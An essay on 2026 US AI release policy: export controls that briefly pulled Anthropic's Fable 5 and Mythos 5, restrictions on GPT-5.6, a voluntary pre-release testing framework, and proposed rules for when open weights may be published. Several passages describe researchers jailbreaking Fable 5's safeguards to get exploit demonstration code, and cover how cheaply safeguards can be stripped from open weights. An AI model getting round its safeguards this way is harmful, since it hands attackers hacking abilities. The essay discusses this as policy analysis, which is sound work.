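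Large banks can afford good AI services, so a shortage of models was probably not their main weakness. Saxe lists more ordinary problems that let attackers into most networks, including old software with known flaws, administrator login pages that anyone can reach, and accounts protected only by a password. AI can help people find and fix these problems, but someone has to be in charge of that work, and releasing another model would not have put anyone in charge at the banks.

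The defensive argument for open release is most convincing when attackers already have a strong model. Defenders then need one at least as good, and an American open model can provide it to those who cannot use a closed service. When the American model is better than any public model, defenders are better off if they have it and attackers do not. Giving it only to approved defenders achieves that but leaves out many small organisations. A monitored public service comes close, but publishing the weights would end the defenders' advantage by giving attackers the same model.

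### What rival states gain

A foreign military has more money and experts than a criminal, and it may want AI for planning and intelligence as well as hacking. It can adapt a released model and keep the result secret. It may also have its own models that nobody outside has seen.

The known case of Chinese military researchers using American weights is the ChatBIT tool, which they built on Llama. It dates from a time when Llama was among the best open models anyone could download, which made it a natural choice.

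Later evidence, including the July 2026 military tender that required DeepSeek, suggests that the Chinese military uses Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee attach an annex to their report on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army. There is little sign that the Chinese military depends on American open weights, though public tenders reveal only part of what it does and its researchers may still be testing American models. An American model that only matched GLM-5.3 would offer it little beyond another model to check answers against.

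An American model six months ahead of China's best models would help China much more than one that only matched them. China's shortage of computing power limits how many large models its companies can train, and a published model would let them skip that training. Running the model also takes chips, but far fewer than training it. By publishing it, an American company would give away the lead that American chip controls are meant to protect.

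Chinese intelligence officers could also run a released model on their own computers to search American software for flaws, and no developer would see their questions or close their accounts. They could train the model further on stolen documents or classified data.

Officials and executives often answer such worries by saying that China already has the technology. The phrase can refer to three different situations:

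- Anyone can already download a model that is just as good.
- A Chinese company has a model that is just as good but has not published it.
- The Chinese government has a secret model that is just as good.

An American release adds almost nothing for all parties only if everyone can already download a comparable model. GLM-5.3 met that condition for models at its level, since Russia, Iran, North Korea and ordinary criminals could all download it.

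In the second and third cases, a Chinese agency might gain little from the American weights, but everyone else would gain a great deal. A ransomware gang, for example, cannot use a model on a private server in Beijing. Americans also cannot check whether a secret Chinese model exists, so a developer who relies on the claim is guessing about the fact it depends on.

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they lacked models as good as the best American ones. American agencies accuse several of them, including Zhipu, of distilling American models without permission. Axios reported that Graphistry had suggested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be a copy made from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the accusations are right, these companies took legal and commercial risks to get part of what published weights would give them in full.

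Saxe argues more convincingly that nobody can stop these abilities from spreading. He says that would take more cooperation between Washington and Beijing than they have managed on other disputes, and that open models follow closed ones within months anyway. The measured gaps support his second point, but even a short delay can be useful. If Mythos 5's weights had come out when GLM-5.3's did, attackers would have gained a model that completed almost twice as many attack-building tasks in six hours as GLM-5.3, and defenders would have lost their time to prepare for it. Once a Chinese company publishes a model as good as Mythos 5, releasing Mythos 5's weights would add little, and the claim that China already has this capability would be correct.

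## The American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, less than a year after the Action Plan left release decisions to developers. Officials thought the models were too dangerous to spread. Critics argued that denying them to allies and paying customers would do more harm to American security. Both models were closed, so the immediate dispute was about selling access, not publishing weights.

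| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public and gives it to selected defenders |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic switches both off |
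| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces that it will release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July |

### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic itself made the first decision to withhold a model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to fix what they could first. It gave access to the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple,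 Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Foreign governments and companies soon asked for access too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent American officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

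The White House was meanwhile arguing over how much control it wanted. Kevin Hassett, who directs its National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the president was due to sign an order on 21 May but pulled it at the last minute, partly because technology executives objected. The version he signed on 2 June was voluntary, as the draft had been, and cut the time for government testing from 90 days to 30.

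Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, whom officials can help choose. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so no procedure existed when Anthropic released Fable 5 one week into that period.

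The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing such a model. This gave developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and the Commerce Department still had its older powers under export law.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected defenders. Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a method of bypassing some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the method to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June.

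The next day officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, an official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at the company told Axios about a 1 p.m. call that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

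Officials mainly blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the flaw. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the flaw and refused to fix it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another reason may have been officials' suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the controls.

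Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, played down the flaw. Anthropic said the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its faults, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It thought no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that recalling every model with a weakness this minor would stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

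Anthropic's later tests strengthened its case. In one instance, the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, what Amazon found added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

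Officials could still reasonably worry about what someone might find next. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique was a step towards one. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that defenders normally ask.

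### How export law reached a hosted model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

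Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick included deemed exports in the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The licence requirement therefore applied to a German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as to a customer in Berlin.

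To obey the letter while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality in real time. A credit card or a US address doesn't prove citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a company's internal tools might automatically send a foreign employee's work to Fable 5. The letter took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

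The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends it text and gets text back, without seeing its weights or code. The bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had written in 2016 that potential access to technology alone did not count as a release.

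The department's best reply would be that distillation lets a rival gradually copy a model from its answers, so sharing the answers amounts to slowly sharing the model. But engineers can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. Lutnick had also justified the ban by citing a provision on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the ban covered Britons and Canadians too.

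On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things as the restricted models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued to overturn the controls. The Commerce Department lifted them a week later.

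Published weights are much harder to restrict, because a letter to the developer does not affect copies that other people already have. The export rules also exempt software that is widely available to the public. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at "chokepoints" that the government can control.

The government would have its best chance of using export law to control open-weight models before their weights are published. Unpublished weights are the technology itself, so sending them abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a customer's question. But officials who stopped a developer from posting weights would probably face a free-speech challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Export law is therefore easiest to enforce against hosted models, which are also the easiest to supervise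 by other means. It had no effect on Kimi K2.7, although Anthropic said that model could do what had alarmed officials.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

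According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. The company agreed to the requirement but objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others.

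The same announcement partly supports the government's caution. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI added that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given the model a "green light", and also quoted a White House official who objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that companies alone decide when to release. But later that month, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they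 did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had just seen those tools used to take a competitor's best models off the market, so it is hard to call its cooperation entirely voluntary.

### The objections from advocates of release

Sacks defended the controls on Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned against restricting access to the best American models. He recalled that Trump had promised to win the AI race by being "pro-innovation" and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The two positions may be consistent, since he had treated Fable 5 as one company's failure to fix one flaw, while the GPT-5.6 request looked like the start of a general policy.

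Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, attacked the controls on the first night. He pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britons from American models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports a warning from Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, that the ban would lead many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. Others thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you describe your product as a munition often enough.

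The most common objection was that delays would give foreign markets to China. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, thought the restrictions might "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in foreign sales. Chinese developers might catch up while American models waited for approval, or customers might leave because they no longer trusted American suppliers.

An 18-day pause does little to help Chinese developers catch up. Axios reported at the time that Chinese models already matched the best American ones in cybersecurity, but the British institute AISI found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Anthropic could also keep working on its next model, because the pause stopped only sales. Long delays for every new model would be more serious. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the leading labs had improved so fast partly because each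 kept trying to overtake the others.

### Reactions from allies

European politicians reacted within days. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned Trump's decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and called for more investment in European computing and research. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, some European experts wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

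*Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (Fortune, 2026) quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, describing Europe's dependence as something "we have always known, but never really felt". The article also notes that the European Commission published a package of measures on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the ban. The package can't have been a response to the ban, but the ban probably made it easier to defend.

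Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected the common description of the ban as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that it was not a deliberate move against any ally. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost the models too. But a European hospital or bank would have lost its service whatever the motive, so it has to plan for a cutoff.

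Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the European Union asked Washington for exemptions. The Next Web (2026) observed that Brussels had to negotiate with the White House rather than with the company whose product it wanted. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* that the shutdown also revived calls for domestic AI in India.

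The United Arab Emirates has tied its AI plans closely to American technology. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister there, said "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help set such controls, so that they could apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes him and A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Bhadelia said governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and to "build around what we can't". Cohere sells models to such governments, so it benefits if they take this view.

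Allies' actions were milder than their words. In the week before the controls ended, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. On 1 July a Commission spokesman said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos, but that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The cutoff showed that Europeans wanted the best American models enough to ask for them back, but nothing suggests that it won Washington any concession from them.

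### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

There appears to be no public count of customers who changed suppliers between 12 and 30 June. OpenRouter's traffic figures are the closest substitute. OpenRouter users can switch easily, so a large reaction to the ban should have appeared there first.

Chinese models already led on OpenRouter before the ban. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was the thirtieth in a row in which Chinese models handled the most text, so the run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. In late June, Axios linked a recent surge in the use of Chinese open models to companies' efforts to spend less on AI.

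Later figures don't show customers leaving American models either. In the week of 3–9 August, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, according to the Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported totals of 61.2 trillion and 21.8 trillion for 7–13 September. The ratio of Chinese to American tokens fell from 3.7 to 2.8 between those weeks.

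These totals vary too much to measure the effect of an 18-day ban. American use more than doubled in the first of those two weeks. The totals may also cover only the most popular models, since the two September figures add up to 83 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled that week. The totals are consistent with either a small loss of customers in June or no loss.

Few customers had much reason to move to a Chinese model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built a product that depended on it. Customers who lost it could go back to Opus 4.8 or try OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both American models. The episode is therefore a poor test of what would happen if Washington cut off a model that a foreign ministry had used for two years.

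The effect on trust could take much longer to appear. AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the ban was "significantly accelerating" the search by companies and countries for AI that nobody else could shut off. A government that starts such a search in June may not buy anything until the following year. It may then choose a Chinese, European or American open-weight model, and it will be hard to tell from that choice whether price or fear of Washington mattered more.

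### The government's best reply

Officials can answer that the pause was short and that Fable 5 was safer when it returned. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and set up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. It promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

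*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, among other commitments, to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick made lifting the controls conditional on some of these commitments. Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years, but these commitments went further. Officials could fairly doubt that they would have got them so quickly by asking.

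Anthropic could give every customer the new classifier only because Fable 5 was a closed model.

The improvement in safety was probably small, however. Anthropic says that the behaviour it blocked was routine defensive work, and that the new classifier interrupts more harmless programming than the old one. When the House committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said that was CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 already had when officials forced it off the market.

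Foreign customers also cannot count on the next pause being short. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. When he let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he had reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The GPT-5.6 preview suggests that officials could have got much of the same benefit with less harm. The limited preview lasted 13 days and gave CAISI time to test the model, and nobody lost a model they were already using. Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, a source close to the company told Axios, and officials had not objected. A request to wait two weeks would have delayed the launch, but it would not have shown every foreign customer that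 the US government could cut off access to an American model in an evening.

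## Which models to release and which to withhold

Two months after the June restrictions on Anthropic, the White House tried to distinguish the models it wanted to test before release from those it wanted people to use widely. On 4 August 2026 officials showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing the strongest closed American models before release. The framework did not cover open-weight models. The same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to use American open-source AI.

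### The August 2026 framework

The framework implements the June executive order on voluntary testing. The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

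A developer that takes part gives the government its model up to 30 days before release. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the final one. An early version may lack the final safeguards, so testing it would reveal less about what the public will get. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who uses it. Employee access is also limited, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this limit to include the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts a company's internal use of its own unreleased model, a subject that many earlier proposals for regulating AI did not cover.

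"Trusted partners" may receive a model before the public does, but it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as one. This uncertainty makes the export offer less attractive, because a ministry in Delhi cannot plan around an American model without knowing whether it will get the model early, a month later or not at all.

The secrecy drew complaints from left and right. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is sensible, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, but knowing which models need testing would not help it do so. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

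Cairncross spoke at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, alongside the head of Reflection AI, which is building open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* quotes Cairncross's hope to "make it competitive, make it the preferential adoption by planet Earth". He thought conventional regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and wanted a flexible arrangement for companies and officials to share information. The article mentions no new money for open models.

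### Reasons for the exemption

The administration had supported open models since the Action Plan, and a testing scheme that delayed them would have worked against that policy. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described the exemption as a possible sign that officials wanted more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

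There is also a technical reason. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in their report on the exemption that open models still trailed the top American closed ones. Officials who have tested the strongest closed models therefore have a fair idea of what open models will be able to do some months later. NTIA used similar reasoning in 2024, when it called closed models good indicators for judging open ones.

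Testing would also burden a small developer more than a large one. OpenAI can keep engineers in Washington for a month while its older models keep earning money. A start-up with one important model would have to provide secure storage, restrict its staff and wait while Chinese competitors kept publishing.

Lobbying may have contributed to the exemption. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing, according to Mitchell. Nvidia profits from open models, but no public evidence shows that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings led to it.

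### The objection that open releases are permanent

Paul Roetzer of SmarterX, an AI education company, said it "seems counterintuitive" to worry so much about the frontier companies while letting anyone publish open weights. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours and bring it back with a better filter, but a company that finds the same flaw in published weights can do neither. Axios reported in July that Dario Amodei makes the same argument. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Testing before publication is therefore the last chance to change what attackers get.

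In August 2026 the exemption probably did little harm, because American open models trailed the best Chinese ones, which anyone could already download. This defence would fail if the rest of the world came to prefer an American open model, as Cairncross wants. Such a model would probably be close to the frontier, and it would then need testing more than a closed model of the same ability.

The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. This reassures the hospitals and start-ups already running them. The government gives up little power by this, since officials have few ways to restrict copies on private computers.

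Some critics thought the exemption would help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The effect is likely to be small, because Chinese developers would not have volunteered for American tests, and a 30-day delay for American closed models is short compared with a lead of four to seven months in hacking ability. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argued more persuasively that a scheme for cooperating with developers before release was never the right tool for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. Washington would have to deal with those through rules on access and government purchasing.

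Some companies that make open models had the opposite fear. They told Nolan that being left out of government testing could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. A bank's security office, for example, may find it easier to approve a model that federal experts have examined. Optional testing would address this concern, but the companies did not know whether they could submit their models. CAISI tests some open models after publication, which helps buyers choose but comes too late to prevent a dangerous release.

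### Changes after August

According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the 4 August briefing that they might add open models to the framework later. On 13 August PYMNTS described a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. This change would correct the framework's main fault. Most open models would remain exempt, and the few that could give attackers new capabilities would go through testing before their weights became public.

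It is unclear whether this change took effect. As of 13 October, the White House had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). US officials had also not decided what to do about Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) reported in mid-October that they had not used the Entity List to punish Chinese developers over the latest accusations of distillation.

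On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) and requires agencies to use the new term in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It does not change the government's policy on release.

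The accord has more to do with release. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on developers of frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
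2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The reported terms do not exempt open models, and several of the signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published weights. Most checking of open models has to happen before release, because a developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. If Nvidia had an outside auditor examine a frontier model before publishing it, the accord would fill part of the gap left by the August framework.

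But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the company's board, and the reported terms don't require a company to stop a release after a bad result. Smaller open-model developers such as Arcee and Reflection did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

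### Publishing only what a rival has already published

A clearer rule would let American companies publish weights only after a rival has published an equally capable model. Each release would then add little risk, because attackers could already download something just as good. The drawback is that American open models would always come out later than equally capable rival models.

How much that matters depends on the delay. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every three months, each with three months of progress over the last. The same number of companies choose an open model each month. They always choose the best one, and they split evenly when two are equally good.

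If an American company publishes an equal model one month after each Chinese release, it wins no new users in the first month and half of them in the other two, or a third overall. If it publishes on the same day, it wins half. To do better, it has to publish first, which gives attackers a model three months ahead of anything else they can download. As before, each month of lead is assumed to let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month.

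| When the American company publishes an equal model | Share of new users it wins | Extra damage from each release |
|---|---|---|
| One month after the Chinese model | 33% | None |
| The same day | 50% | None |
| One month before | 67% | $30 million |

The numbers are invented, but they show that much of the disadvantage of coming second comes from being slow. A company could finish and test its model in advance, then publish it as soon as a Chinese model of the same level appears. Going from second place to first would win another third of new users over the slow approach, but would cause $120 million in damage a year for four releases. Nobody has estimated what those users would be worth to American security.

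Customers care about things besides quality. An American model released second can still win customers if it runs faster, costs less to host or comes with better support. Nvidia, for example, has tried to compete on speed. Some buyers don't trust Chinese models and would choose an American one of equal quality.

The rule would hardly affect the small models that account for most downloads, because they are usually far less capable than the largest open models. American companies could publish the best small models in the world without exceeding the abilities of GLM-5.3. Large models, which fewer people can run, are the only ones where they would come second.

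Officials would still have to decide what counts as a match. By Zhipu's figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. An average of many tests could hide that difference. The rule would work better if a model had to stay within the public level on each dangerous ability separately. A company could then publish a model that was ahead at translation or medical paperwork as long as it wasn't ahead at hacking. Programming would be the difficult case, because it is one of the main things customers want and a model that is better at it is often better at hacking too.

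The comparison would also have to include running costs, since a cheaper model lets a criminal make more attempts for the same money.

A more serious weakness is that the rule lets Chinese companies determine when American models are released. If the Chinese government stopped them from publishing their best models, American companies would have to stop at the same level, just when customers were looking for a new supplier. Advocates of release would call this a wasted opportunity, but withholding would also achieve the most then, because a dangerous ability would stay out of public reach for as long as both countries held back.

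If a rule let American developers publish models slightly ahead of Chinese ones, Chinese developers could build on each American model and publish something better, which would permit a still stronger American release. Each small lead might look harmless on its own, but the repeated releases could quickly make every attacker more capable.

### Published proposals for timing releases

Several published proposals use other triggers for release. The Manhattan Institute would release open models on a schedule, which would let customers plan better than if each release had to wait for a rival's. The two rules could be combined if evaluators compared each scheduled model with the best public one and postponed its release when the gap was too large. Customers would then know when to expect a model, but not exactly how good it would be.

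Thinking Machines, the American start-up that published an open-weight model in July, proposed offering a model first through a monitored service. According to SmarterX's summary, the company's plan, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, would widen access in stages, up to full publication of the weights, only when the evidence supports it. This lets a developer see how people misuse a model before it is too late to withdraw the model. But misuse of a monitored service may be a poor guide to misuse of downloaded weights, since attackers who want to avoid detection will wait for the download.

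The small "analog" models that Upadhyay and colleagues would require from large labs avoid much of the timing problem. But they would not give a foreign ministry an American alternative to Kimi K3, and an analog distilled from a very capable model could still need testing.

### If AI speeds up AI research

All of these rules assume that an American lead shrinks at a fairly steady rate. That may stop being true if AI does much of the work of making better AI. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of its best Chinese rival, and both make a month of progress every month, so the lead stays at six months. If the American lab's newest model then doubles the speed of its research, and the lab keeps the model to itself, it makes 12 months of progress in the next six months while its rival makes six. The lead grows to 12 months' worth of progress.

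If the lab publishes the weights instead, the rival gets the same model immediately and can use it to speed up its own research. The rival would probably not get the full benefit, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and China has far less of it than the United States. Even so, publishing would greatly shrink a lead that had been growing. Selling public access to the model while keeping the weights private would give away less, though a rival could still rent the model through resellers and use it for research.

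The gains from foreign adoption come more slowly. A welfare ministry may take two years to choose and approve a model, and American companies hope to keep it as a customer for many years after that. If AI improves very quickly, it may become good enough to rewrite and retest the ministry's software in days. The ministry could then switch models cheaply, and the dependence that Washington expected from the sale would disappear before the United States had gained much from it.

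The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its authors all judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If these forecasts are right, a model released in 2027 could give a rival the means to catch up before most foreign ministries have chosen a supplier.

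The forecasts are uncertain. They rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab. They also shifted a lot in this update and could shift again. Before it, even the author with the shortest timeline gave at most a 50% chance that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to affect society more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November, they argue that people and organisations will have to change before AI transforms much, and that the pace will depend more on those changes than on the models' abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on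 open-ended ones.

If organisations adopt AI slowly, the case for winning foreign users is much stronger, because influence would come from years of work inside hospitals, banks and ministries. But those organisations would also take a long time to choose a model. A ministry that needs two years to adopt one will not choose Qwen just because an American company waited four months to publish its strongest weights. Slow adoption therefore supports a long effort to spread good American models, but gives little reason to rush out the most capable one.

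It also offers limited reassurance about hacking. AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, and writing exploits is one of them, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Criminal gangs can also adopt new tools without going through a procurement process. Kapoor and his co-authors call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and on that point they are closer to advocates who want defenders to have strong models.

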